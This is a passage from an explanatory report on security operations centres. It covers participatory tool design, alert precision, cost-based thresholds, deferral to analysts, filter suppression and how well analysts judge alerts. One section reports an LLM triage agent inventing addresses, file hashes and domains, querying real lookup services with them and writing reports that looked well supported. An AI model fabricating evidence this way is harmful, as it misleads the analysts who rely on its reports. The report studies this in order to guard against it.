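| Incomplete view of devices and network | 71% | 60% |
| Too many false alarms | 13% | 20% |

A team that spoke only to the managers would probably set out to automate more. One manager, unhappy that the SOC met its response deadlines 87 per cent of the time, proposed "automation" as the solution. An analyst complained that many managers cared more about automation than about the work and did not realise that quality was falling. Analysts did not oppose automation as such. One was pleased that software now collected the morning's figures for 20 clients in a couple of minutes, which used to take an hour.

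Comparing people in different companies may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Two analysts thought their SOC's reports lacked context, while their own managers thought the reports were fine. Another participant, whose manager saw nothing wrong with the SOC's threat intelligence, had no way to suggest improvements to supervisors.

Few people in either group called false alarms a major problem, although other practitioners say a low false-alarm rate is among the things they most want in a new tool. Kokulu and colleagues' participants all corrected false alarms by hand and may have stopped seeing this work as a problem, so an interviewer who asked only about "problems" could miss it.

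The sample is so small that one analyst's answer changes a percentage by 12 points or more, and in some cases a manager chose which analyst took part. The interviews are good evidence that a team will get different answers depending on whom it asks, but they don't show whether following the analysts' answers would have produced a better SOC.

### An agent built by people who did the job

Researchers who do the job themselves rely less on other people's descriptions of it. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that researchers developed after working as Tier 1 analysts in a university SOC. The agent reads an alert ticket, looks up suspicious items in the threat-information service VirusTotal, searches the SOC's logs, and writes a report with a suggested severity and next steps. The model runs locally because SOC data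 is too sensitive to send to an outside provider.

The researchers ran ten real tickets through the agent and also investigated each one by hand. The agent found relevant threat information in eight cases and produced false or irrelevant material in the other two. The model sometimes invented an internet address, a file's digital fingerprint or a domain name, sent it to the lookup tools, and based the report on what came back. Because the lookup was real, such a report could seem well supported. The researchers could see the error because they had logged all of the agent's tool calls.

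This partly vindicates the analysts at a university SOC who refused to rely on an assistant's text and wanted screenshots of each lookup. A screenshot proves that the lookup happened, but the analyst still has to check that the address in it came from the ticket.

The study is weak evidence for early involvement, and Albanese and colleagues present it as a feasibility test. Eight successes in ten tickets are compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. They did not time the analysts or compare the agent with one built without the fieldwork. They also state that their framework would have significantly improved a SOC's ability to detect and limit attacks like those on Sony Pictures in 2014 and the US Democratic National Committee in 2016, but this is conjecture.

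Analysts used the other assistant much more once it supplied screenshots, which is a more useful measurement. But this is a before-and-after count of use in one workplace, and it doesn't show whether the analysts reached better verdicts. The two research teams also overlap, so the studies don't corroborate each other independently.

### Why there is no clean comparison

Medical research has come closer to a fair test. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes a randomised trial in 28 primary care clinics that compared two software alerts meant to improve how doctors prescribe beta-blockers for heart failure. One alert followed the vendor's specifications. The other drew on repeated input from stakeholders at several levels, established design practice, and a framework for introducing new tools. Because the second alert combined all three, a difference between the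 alerts could not be attributed to stakeholder input alone.

Many trials are even less informative on this point because they compare a new alert with no alert. *Human-centered design of clinical decision support for management of hypertension* (Garabedian, Gannon and colleagues, 2022) describes using workplace sessions and group design meetings to develop an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* follows up a trial, apparently of the same alert, in which doctors in the comparison group gave their usual care without seeing the alert. Such a trial can measure the alert's benefit, but not how much of that benefit came from doctors' contributions to the design.

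A security operations centre (SOC) could run a cleaner experiment to isolate what users contribute to a design. Two teams would design the same tool with the same detector, budget and deadline, but only one team could talk to analysts. The SOC's alert software would then assign the two designs at random. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes similar rapid randomised trials of design changes inside live health-record systems. The SOC would compare the minutes spent per alert and the share of attacks that analysts escalated, using planted attacks because real ones are too rare. This experiment is missing from the literature, probably because few organisations want to pay for the same tool twice.

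The remaining evidence comes from more case studies and participants' own reports. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, cite projects in logistics, clinical decision support and public-sector recommendation systems as evidence that involving frontline users can improve performance and uncover risks that developers miss. *The Right to AI* (2025) discusses nine participatory projects, and participants report trusting algorithmic decisions more and understanding them better. This understanding should help operators, though greater trust helps only if the system is trustworthy.

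### How much say participants get

If the benefits are hard to find, it may be partly because participants rarely get to change much. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods in fields such as education, healthcare and public services.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
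| Involved stakeholders in shaping the user interface | 80 |
| Let project leads choose most of the participants | 74 |
| Asked stakeholders for their preferences or values | 68 |
| Asked for them only once | 57 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved stakeholders in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took their input on the type of model, its features, its objectives or its decision thresholds | 8 |
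| Involved community stakeholders throughout | 3 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI | 0 |

Delgado and colleagues place projects on a spectrum from consulting stakeholders, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the design process. Most of the 80 projects were at the consulting end. The row on models and thresholds matters a great deal for a future operator, because an analyst who helps lay out the alert screen but has no say over the threshold can't influence how many alerts arrive.

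The zero in the last row may partly reflect the search, which was for papers about designing AI systems. A project whose users talked everyone out of AI would probably not have turned up, and Delgado and colleagues give much the same explanation. But their interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners suggest that the search isn't the only reason. Organisations had often already decided whether to use AI, and stakeholders could discuss only how to use it.

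A newer catalogue, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), covers 131 projects and records participation in problem formulation in 85 of them. It includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and it concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, so 8 in 80 and 85 in 131 do not show a trend. Mushkani also warns against treating the figures as estimates for the whole field. In both collections, participation in work on the model itself is scarce. Mushkani found it in model training in 16 projects and in model development in 9.

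### Objections to involving users, and replies

Critics of participation worry that consulting people without giving them power lends legitimacy to decisions others have already made. *Power to the People?* (2022) calls for more clarity about what participation is and whom it is supposed to serve. Practitioners often reply that a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". That defence is fair if the two hours could have changed something, which Mushkani's minimum standard for documentation offers a way to check. A project team should be able to state who took part, at which stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input reached those decisions. A SOC could meet this standard if, before buying a detector, it had its Tier 1 analysts decide how many alerts they can properly investigate per shift, and then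 refused any threshold that produced more. A workshop that only produces a wish list would not meet it. Users do not need control of the whole project for it to meet the standard, and Delgado and colleagues do not claim that they should always have it.

Participation also takes effort, which is often unpaid. A participant in one of Mushkani and colleagues' workshops said that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. SOC analysts similarly need time away from the alert queue, which they rarely get unless a manager grants it. The Stanford researchers recommend that managers set rules, such as a deadline for experts to answer developers' emails.

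Some projects save effort by using stand-ins for real users. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions one in which educators imagined themselves as children to help design an educational AI. In another, a participant trained a model to vote on their behalf about how to allocate resources, for an unspecified length of time. The model would keep voting the same way even if the participant's views changed. Paying real users for a few well-chosen sessions seems a safer way to save effort.

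Users may defend the way they work now. One analyst told Kokulu and colleagues that when a tool failed, the team could always do the job by hand, which is admirable but could become a reason never to fix the tool. Albanese and colleagues also worry that an agent that learns from analysts could reinforce their biases. Developers can guard against both problems by treating users' accounts of their work as evidence and their opinions of a design as predictions to test on past cases. Resistance is sometimes well founded, as it was with the text-only lookups. Enthusiasm needs testing too, since the buyers of IBM's QRadar Advisor loved a graph that very few analysts could use.

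Experts can't always state what they know. An analyst may dismiss an alert in seconds because it "looks like the backup server", yet struggle to explain what gave it away. This is called tacit knowledge, a concept Albanese and colleagues trace to the scholar Michael Polanyi. To capture it, they place a researcher in the SOC as an apprentice. The researcher learns the work by doing it beside the analysts, describes what they do, and builds tools from that description. The analysts' habits change as the tools come into use, and the cycle starts again. Albanese and colleagues report that this kind of fieldwork, done over more than a decade in several SOCs, led to tools that fitted readily into analysts' work. They consider part-time or short stays sufficient. Members of the same research group did the fieldwork and judged the results, so confirmation by outsiders would be welcome. Still, a questionnaire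 seems unlikely to recover the same knowledge.

Better contact with operators does not settle their conflicts with the people their decisions affect. With the 02:40 login, the analyst may want to freeze the account at once, while an employee working to a deadline abroad would much prefer a phone call first. Some of those affected can't take part at all. A public-sector interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that children had no agency in one such project because they were legally considered incapable of making decisions.

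Those who can take part might rank a list of options, which is quick but limits them to options someone else wrote. Or they might meet and debate, which takes longer but lets them change their minds and can produce a new option, such as blocking downloads while leaving email open. If the two sides still disagree, someone has to choose between them, and the designers should find out who that is before they set the threshold.

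## Choosing which cases reach a person

Before a SOC switches on a detector, it can estimate the workload from the base rate, the detection rate (the share of real threats that raise an alert) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that raise one). If it expects more alerts than the staff can read, someone has to choose which cases reach a person and what happens to the rest.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong 99 times in 100

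Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N events, Nb are threats, and Nbd of those raise an alert. The other N(1 − b) events are harmless, and N(1 − b)f of them raise an alert too. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a SOC's systems record 100,000 events a day, 10 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks. The table shows the daily workload at two false-alarm rates if each alert takes an analyst ten minutes.

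| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that raise an alert | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless events that raise an alert | 999.9 | 100 |
| All alerts | about 1,010 | about 110 |
| Precision | 1% | 9% |
| Analysts' time | 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts | 18 hours, or 2.3 shifts |

The alerts in the first column are still informative. They raise the odds that an event is an attack 99-fold (d divided by f), from 1:9,999 to 1:101.

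Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. A detector that caught every attack would find one more every ten days, which may well be worth having, but 99 per cent of its alerts would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would save almost 19 shifts a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about the base rate, so that only one harmless event in 10,000 raised an alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* credits the researcher Axelsson with working out this problem for intrusion detection, and describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

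People use "false-positive rate" for two different numbers, which adds to the confusion. A vendor may mean the share of harmless events that raise an alert, which is 1 per cent in the first column, while an analyst may mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 99 per cent in the same column.

### What one SOC received in four years

SOCs rarely share their alert logs. One exception is the nine-person SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which guards a research network with more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115.6 million alerts that the SOC's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. Until August 2020 the monitor averaged about 135,000 alerts a day. From December 2020 it averaged about 25,000, and a new system handled 45 per cent of those automatically,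 mostly by blocking the address behind them. That left about 13,800 a day. If all nine people had worked every day and done nothing else, they could have spent 19 seconds on each alert.

With two SOC analysts, the researchers then sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, but the activity was legitimate | 49% |
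| Unknown | 24% |

This monitor's precision is therefore 0.01 per cent if only successful attacks count as real, and at least 27 per cent if failed attempts count too. The smaller figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the 1,114 alerts behind it came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them.

In that attack, early on 10 November 2021, someone got into a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning machines elsewhere on the internet. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. The server raised 1,100 alerts in four hours, while an average machine on the network raised 0.14. A queue that ranked machines by their number of alerts would probably have put it near the top. Yang and colleagues also found that all three attacks produced unusually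 rare combinations of alerts. This is promising, but three attacks studied afterwards can't show how well ranking by rarity would work on a normal day.

Four of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC recorded between 2018 and 2022 triggered no relevant network alert. The owners of the stolen accounts noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the other two. The SOC monitored an open research network, where logins from other continents are ordinary, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so a bank's figures could be quite different.

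### The argument over what counts as false

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in 200. The researchers then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. One lead analyst said that 99 per cent of alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them all.

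These answers seem to contradict Kokulu and colleagues, whose interviewees rarely called false alarms a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about words. Some of their interviewees used "false alarm" only for a tool's mistakes and "benign trigger" for a correct match on permitted activity, such as an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps. Someone who uses the words this way can be overwhelmed by useless alerts and still report few false alarms. This explanation is plausible. The further claim that most false positives are benign triggers rests on the experience of a handful of interviewees, though the 49 per cent that Yang and colleagues measured gives it some support.

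The boundary isn't always clear. One client of an interviewee's SOC sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. The same two words are a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule had matched the text it was written to match, but there was no attack. The SOC could not turn the rule off, because real attacks use those words too.

A benign trigger takes as much of an analyst's time as a tool's mistake does, but the remedy is different. A bad rule needs rewriting, while a benign trigger calls for a record that the activity is allowed, and somebody has to keep that record current. One interviewee's team spent time on a flood of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking team sat at the next desk and did not know what the traffic was. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent apparent attacker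 in the log, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

### How many alerts a person can handle

Recent industry reports also describe more alerts than people can read, but they come from companies with a commercial interest. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the security company TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would need nearly 94 full-time analysts. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. The paper also cites SANS's 2025 survey of SOCs as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up and nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

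TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute study commissioned by Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. The average organisation in the study received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them, and investigated 37 per cent. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, so either much of the work is automatic or "investigated" often means a quick look.

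*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people, and that 79 per cent of SOCs operate around the clock. Staffing one seat at all hours takes 21 shifts a week, or just over four people, so a team of ten can fill about two seats. At ten minutes per alert, two seats can review 288 alerts a day, compared with the 1,010 that the detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would send them.

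Process plants instead start with how many alarms one operator can handle. ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms in such plants, treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. It counts more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, has a similar benchmark. At one alarm every ten minutes, the 13,800 daily alerts at the supercomputing centre would require 96 people on duty at all hours.

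An alarm in a control room should mean that the operator, who is also running the plant, has to do something, whereas many SOC alerts need only a look. A plant's engineers also decide which conditions should trigger an alarm, while a SOC's load depends partly on what attackers are doing. When a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software became public, for example, scanning for it produced large peaks in the supercomputing centre's alerts.

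### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the detector gives each event a probability p of being a threat. An alert on a harmless event costs C_false, which is mostly an analyst's time. A real threat that raises no alert costs C_miss. The expected cost of raising an alert is then (1 − p)C_false, and the expected cost of not raising one is pC_miss. Raising the alert is cheaper when (1 − p)C_false is less than pC_miss, which rearranges to

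p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 3 per cent of the events scored at 3 per cent are threats. It also assumes that an analyst who is alerted to a real threat will stop it.

To see what it implies, take the same 100,000 events and 10 attacks, with invented scores.

| Kind of event | Number per day | Probability of attack | Attacks expected |
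| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very suspicious | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Suspicious | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Slightly odd | 1,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| Ordinary | 98,890 | 0.0005% | 0.5 |

If ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $10, the best threshold depends on the cost of a miss as follows.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Events that raise an alert | Alerts per day | Shifts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
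| $1,000 | 1% | Very suspicious and suspicious | 110 | 2.3 |
| $1 million | 0.001% | All but the ordinary | 1,110 | 23 |
| $10 million | 0.0001% | All | 100,000 | 2,083 |

The last row is correct. Reading all the ordinary events would cost about $1 million a day and prevent, on average, half of a $10 million attack. But no SOC can find 2,083 analysts for today's shift, so when a miss is very costly, the threshold selects more events than the staff have time to read.

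*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening*, a survey, finds that designers in practice set a limit on the share of real threats they are willing to miss, typically under 2 per cent in production systems, and suppress as many alerts as they can within that limit. At 2 per cent, a system facing ten attacks a day would miss one every five days. Designers accept such misses even though the survey describes the damage from a wrongly suppressed alert as unbounded, which, taken literally, would put the threshold at zero and rule out suppressing anything.

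When staff time is the limit, the best policy is to rank the events and read from the top. Two shifts can read 96 alerts, which covers the ten very suspicious events and 86 of the suspicious ones, and catches 7.6 attacks on average. The working threshold is then 3 per cent, whether a miss costs $1,000 or $10 million, because each alert added to a full queue pushes another one out. The cost formula therefore can't set the threshold for a team at its limit, but it does support hiring. A third shift would catch about 0.47 more attacks a day and a fourth only 0.07 more, but at $1 million per miss, even the fourth would prevent $72,000 of damage for $480 in wages.

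Some misses also do more damage than others. A 1 per cent chance of an intruder on the server that stores everyone's passwords deserves attention before a 3 per cent chance of one on the lobby screen, so the ranking should multiply probability by damage. This requires a list of which machines matter, and according to the survey, organisations without one are unlikely to benefit from advanced ranking. Researchers have built models that choose which alerts to review when staff time is limited, but the survey's examples mostly come from simulations.

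The costs in the formula also depend on who bears them. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed some people who worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks. Analysts at these companies passed nearly anything suspicious to the client, because a missed attack could bring a fine or make them look incompetent, and the client's staff had to deal with the false alarms. A provider in this position will prefer a lower threshold than its client would choose, and a contract that penalises only misses widens the difference.

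### When the machine should pass a case to a person

A system that can disconnect a laptop by itself has three choices: ignore the event, disconnect the laptop, or pass the case to an analyst. The last of these is deferral. Ignoring the event has an expected cost of pC_miss, and disconnecting has (1 − p)C_false, where C_false is now the cost of cutting off a harmless machine. Deferral costs the analyst's time plus the analyst's own expected errors:

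cost of deferral = r + p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × w × C_false

Here r is the cost of the review, m is the share of real threats that the analyst misses, and w is the share of harmless cases in which the analyst disconnects the machine. The system should defer when this sum is smaller than both other costs.

Suppose a review costs $10, a missed theft costs $50,000, and the analyst misses 10 per cent of real threats and disconnects 5 per cent of harmless machines. The best policy then depends on the machine.

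| Machine | Cost of a wrong disconnection | Ignore if p is below | Pass to an analyst | Disconnect automatically if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary laptop | $500 | 0.08% | 0.08% to 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Shared file server | $5,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% to 49% | 49% |
| Server that runs a production line | $50,000 | 5.3% | 5.3% to 90% | 90% |

Cutting off a laptop on a 9 per cent suspicion can cost less than sending the case to an analyst. At 9 per cent, there are about ten harmless laptops for every theft, and disconnecting all ten costs about $5,000. Relying on an analyst who misses one theft in ten also costs an average of $5,000 per theft, before counting the analyst's time. If the analyst missed only 1 per cent of thefts, the upper limit for laptops would rise from 8.5 to about 48 per cent, and the analyst would see many more of the serious cases. The value of deferral therefore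 depends on the analyst's error rate, which may change after a long run of false alarms.

Designers sometimes forget that the person who receives an alert may do nothing. Before the retailer Target lost its customers' card data in 2013, its new detection tool had flagged the malware. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. A security operations center in Bangalore saw the alarm and escalated it to another in Minneapolis, which took no action.

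The simplest way to implement deferral is to set two cut-offs on the detector's confidence. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Muric and Minton (2026) study this design in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. In their simulations, widening the band between the cut-offs beyond some point adds reviews but improves accuracy very little. That point depends on how the confidence scores are distributed, so one organisation's cut-offs may not suit another.

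Learned deferral replaces fixed cut-offs with a model that predicts, from past cases, when a person would do better. It could learn, for example, that analysts are good at judging odd logins but poor at judging encrypted traffic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* discusses one such system, L2DHF, whose developers reported 37 per cent fewer deferrals and better ranking of alerts. These results are weak grounds for trusting the system with a real queue, because the feedback came from simulated analysts working on public test data and the developers did not disclose what they had compared the system with.

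A third approach sorts actions by how easily someone can reverse them. The security experts whom Roch and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way, and the approach largely agrees with the table above, since an action that is easy to undo has a low C_false. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko et al., 2023) describes a shipping company whose network filter automatically blocks suspicious traffic. When a rule blocks too much legitimate traffic, staff change it to only raise an alert. Such fixed rules need no probabilities and are easy to audit, which also makes them attractive for approving the actions of AI agents. However, they treat a near-certain attack on a critical server the same way as a faint suspicion of one.

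### Two systems with the same accuracy and different review loads

How much work deferral saves depends on whether the system's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, compared 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The policy under test accepted verdicts at or above a cut-off and sent the others to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

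R = ca + (1 − c)h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers chose a cut-off for each agent on half the cases. They then checked on the other half whether they could be statistically confident that reliability was at least 76 per cent.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula implies that about 84 per cent of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. An organisation with 1,000 cases a day and ten-minute reviews would need two extra reviewer shifts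 a day with GPT-5.4.

No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, so no arrangement in the study could be more than 90 per cent reliable. GPT-5.4's policy would still have met the target if reviewers were right at least 80.5 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 5's if they were right at least 67.7 per cent of the time. Reviewers may well do worse than usual, because the policies send them the harder cases.

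The comparison also depends on how finely graded an agent's confidence values are. Two other agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet a person had to review 61.9 per cent of Qwen's cases and only 33.9 per cent of MiniMax's, because the nearest cut-off available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and met the target only when a person reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues call comparisons at a single target noisy. The result is therefore good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine the review load, but weaker evidence about which of the two agents to buy.

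Accuracy would be an even less useful guide in a SOC, where attacks are rare. In the medical test, nearly half the correct answers were "yes". If only 10 of 100,000 events were attacks, a system that called every event harmless would be 99.99 per cent accurate but miss all 10.

### How analysts' verdicts change the rules

Analysts' verdicts lead to changes in detection rules as well as tuning trained models. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 people at nine organisations who write or revise rules for network detectors. Typically, a rule writer starts with a known threat, looks for something distinctive in the traffic, tests the rule on real traffic and puts it into service. If analysts then complain of noise, the writer narrows the rule or switches it off.

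A narrow rule may miss the next variant of the same malware, but broadening it also flags more legitimate traffic. All 17 interviewees judged a rule by how many alerts it raises, and 16 mentioned false alarms. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response, where people deal with the consequences.

Workload explains much of this. Several interviewees remembered a supplier's rule that flagged every use of an old file-sharing protocol. Attackers exploit the protocol, but many companies still used it legitimately, and the rule produced so many alerts that, in one interviewee's words, "it broke everything". At another SOC, analysts could process around 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number they received. When its purchased rules became noisy, the SOC disabled them and accepted the loss of coverage. Editing such rules is rarely practical because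 the supplier's next update overwrites the changes.

Rule writers accept more false alerts for serious threats. One would accept a rule with half its alerts false if the behaviour it detected was truly malicious. That is still very strict by the cost formula, under which an alert with an even chance of being real is worth raising whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. The writers evidently set such strict limits to ration analysts' time.

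As a shortcut for testing, one team considered a new rule well written if it raised no alerts on traffic from the team's biggest clients. This test catches rules that would overwhelm the SOC with alerts, but a rule that could never detect anything would also pass.

The feedback is therefore mostly about false alarms, because analysts notice those the same day but don't learn of a missed attack until someone discovers the damage. Vermeer and colleagues found hardly any organised process for using missed attacks to improve the rules. The SOCs tried to compensate by following news of attacks elsewhere. Yang and colleagues do give an example of a missed attack leading to a new rule. An intruder at the supercomputing centre used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off an alert. The SOC wrote a rule for that behaviour, and the rule later caught an insider doing the same thing.

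Seven of the 17 interviewees worked for one company and most of the others were fairly senior, so the exact counts are less informative than the overall pattern. When asked what they would improve, six said they wanted better documentation of the rules, including a history of changes. Without that history, a new analyst can't tell whether a colleague narrowed a rule for a good reason or just to reduce the workload during a bad week.

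### What suppression can hide

Filters that remove alerts before anyone sees them can save a lot of work. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* reports that DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by about 90 per cent in its developers' evaluation. DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events, and an analyst labels the whole group at once, so one wrong label can dismiss every later case that looks similar. Another filter kept 99.6 per cent of highly critical alerts at the one organisation where researchers tested it. The survey found few such field results among its 87 core studies and notes that researchers seldom report defences against attackers who imitate harmless activity to get past a filter.

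Overloaded analysts also suppress alerts by hand. The survey describes analysts who use blanket rules to silence a whole type of alert, or who read only the alerts that a tool has marked as severe. Both habits leave blind spots that a patient attacker can use. In the 02:40 case, a rule that silences alerts about foreign logins because so many employees travel would have removed the first sign of the theft.

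Even merging alerts can discard evidence. When an outside address scanned 200 machines at the supercomputing centre, the monitor recorded a single alert and left out the list of machines. This sensibly shortens the queue, but for nearly half the alerts in the later period, Yang and colleagues could not identify the target machine from the alert. They recovered many of the missing addresses from connection logs, which the SOC can keep for only two years. A merged alert should at least include the list, or a link to it, so that an investigator can later see which machines the attacker reached.

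Merging can also reveal attacks, as it would with the 02:40 login and the file copying. In risk-based alerting, each odd event adds points to a user's or machine's total, and an alert goes out only when the total passes a limit. Suppliers report large reductions in the number of alerts in their documentation, but the survey found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial versions.

A filter that learns from analysts' verdicts can't learn that it is wrongly removing a type of attack, because analysts give verdicts only on the alerts that get through. A SOC can have someone check a random sample of the suppressed alerts, which will show fairly quickly if the filter is removing many real threats, but not if it is removing only a few. If one suppressed alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack and an analyst checks 20 a day, finding the first will take 500 days on average. Planting harmless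 imitations of attacks shows much sooner whether the filter removes real ones, at least for the kinds of attack imitated.

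## How well operators judge alerts

An operator reviews the alerts that get past a SOC's filters and can correct the system's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Review is worthwhile only if the corrections outweigh the new mistakes, and a formula gives the break-even point.

### The break-even condition for review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share w of the right ones. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w, so review reduces errors only when

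e·c > (1 − e)·w

If a system errs 5 per cent of the time, about 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of those fixes 30. Review improves the results only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 30 of the 950 right outputs, so w, the share of right outputs spoiled, must stay below about 3.2 per cent. If the same reviewer overturns one right output in 25, that spoils 38 and leaves the results worse than before.

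The better the system, the stricter the limit becomes. The table assumes that the reviewer still corrects 60 per cent of wrong outputs.

| System's error rate (e) | Review helps only if w is below |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

The condition assumes that there are only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong one always gives the right one. It also assumes that both kinds of error cost the same and that the reviewer's time is free. Security work rarely meets the assumption about costs. In an alert queue, a correction means dismissing a false alarm, which saves some work, while a wrongly overturned output is a real attack that the analyst dismisses. Each side of the inequality then needs its own cost:

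e·c·C_false > (1 − e)·w·C_miss

Here e is the share of alerts that are false.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a mathematical model. Before review, the modelled system detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 14.3 per cent. If analysts who recognise 90 per cent of real attacks review every alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7 per cent, but the detection rate also falls, to 88.5 per cent. Among 100,000 events with 100 attacks, the review would clear about 13,600 false alarms but also dismiss about ten real attacks. The review is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 1,400 times as much harm as a false alarm.

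The model includes an assumption about how good its analysts are. Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, measured the effect of an analyst's review in an exercise with attacks on five computer networks over four days. They compared an intrusion detector's raw output with the alarms left after a system administrator had analysed it. The administrator significantly raised the share of alarms that were real attacks, without significantly lowering the chance of detecting an attack. So review can improve on the detector's raw output, at least when the reviewer is competent and has time to think.

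### Twelve analysts and six of their own cases

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts in a European SOC on real alarms the SOC had received some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases and could use their normal tools, but not AI. For each case, they wrote down whether they thought the alarm was true or false, and why.

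| What caused the alarm | True or false alarm | Right verdicts (of 12) | Right explanations (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled scan for security weaknesses | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | False | 9 | 3 |
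| Malicious script in quarantine | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83 per cent, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the real cause. (The published totals include 22 right explanations, one fewer than the case-by-case counts add up to.)

All six cases were alarms but only two were real attacks, so the detector by itself was right 33 per cent of the time. The analysts cleared 41 of the 48 false alarms they saw between them and failed to recognise five of the 24 real ones, so they were right 83 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement by the break-even condition, but it is less impressive given that an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67 per cent. Failing to recognise about a fifth of real attacks would also be serious in live work, although a security tool had already blocked both of the real attacks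 here.

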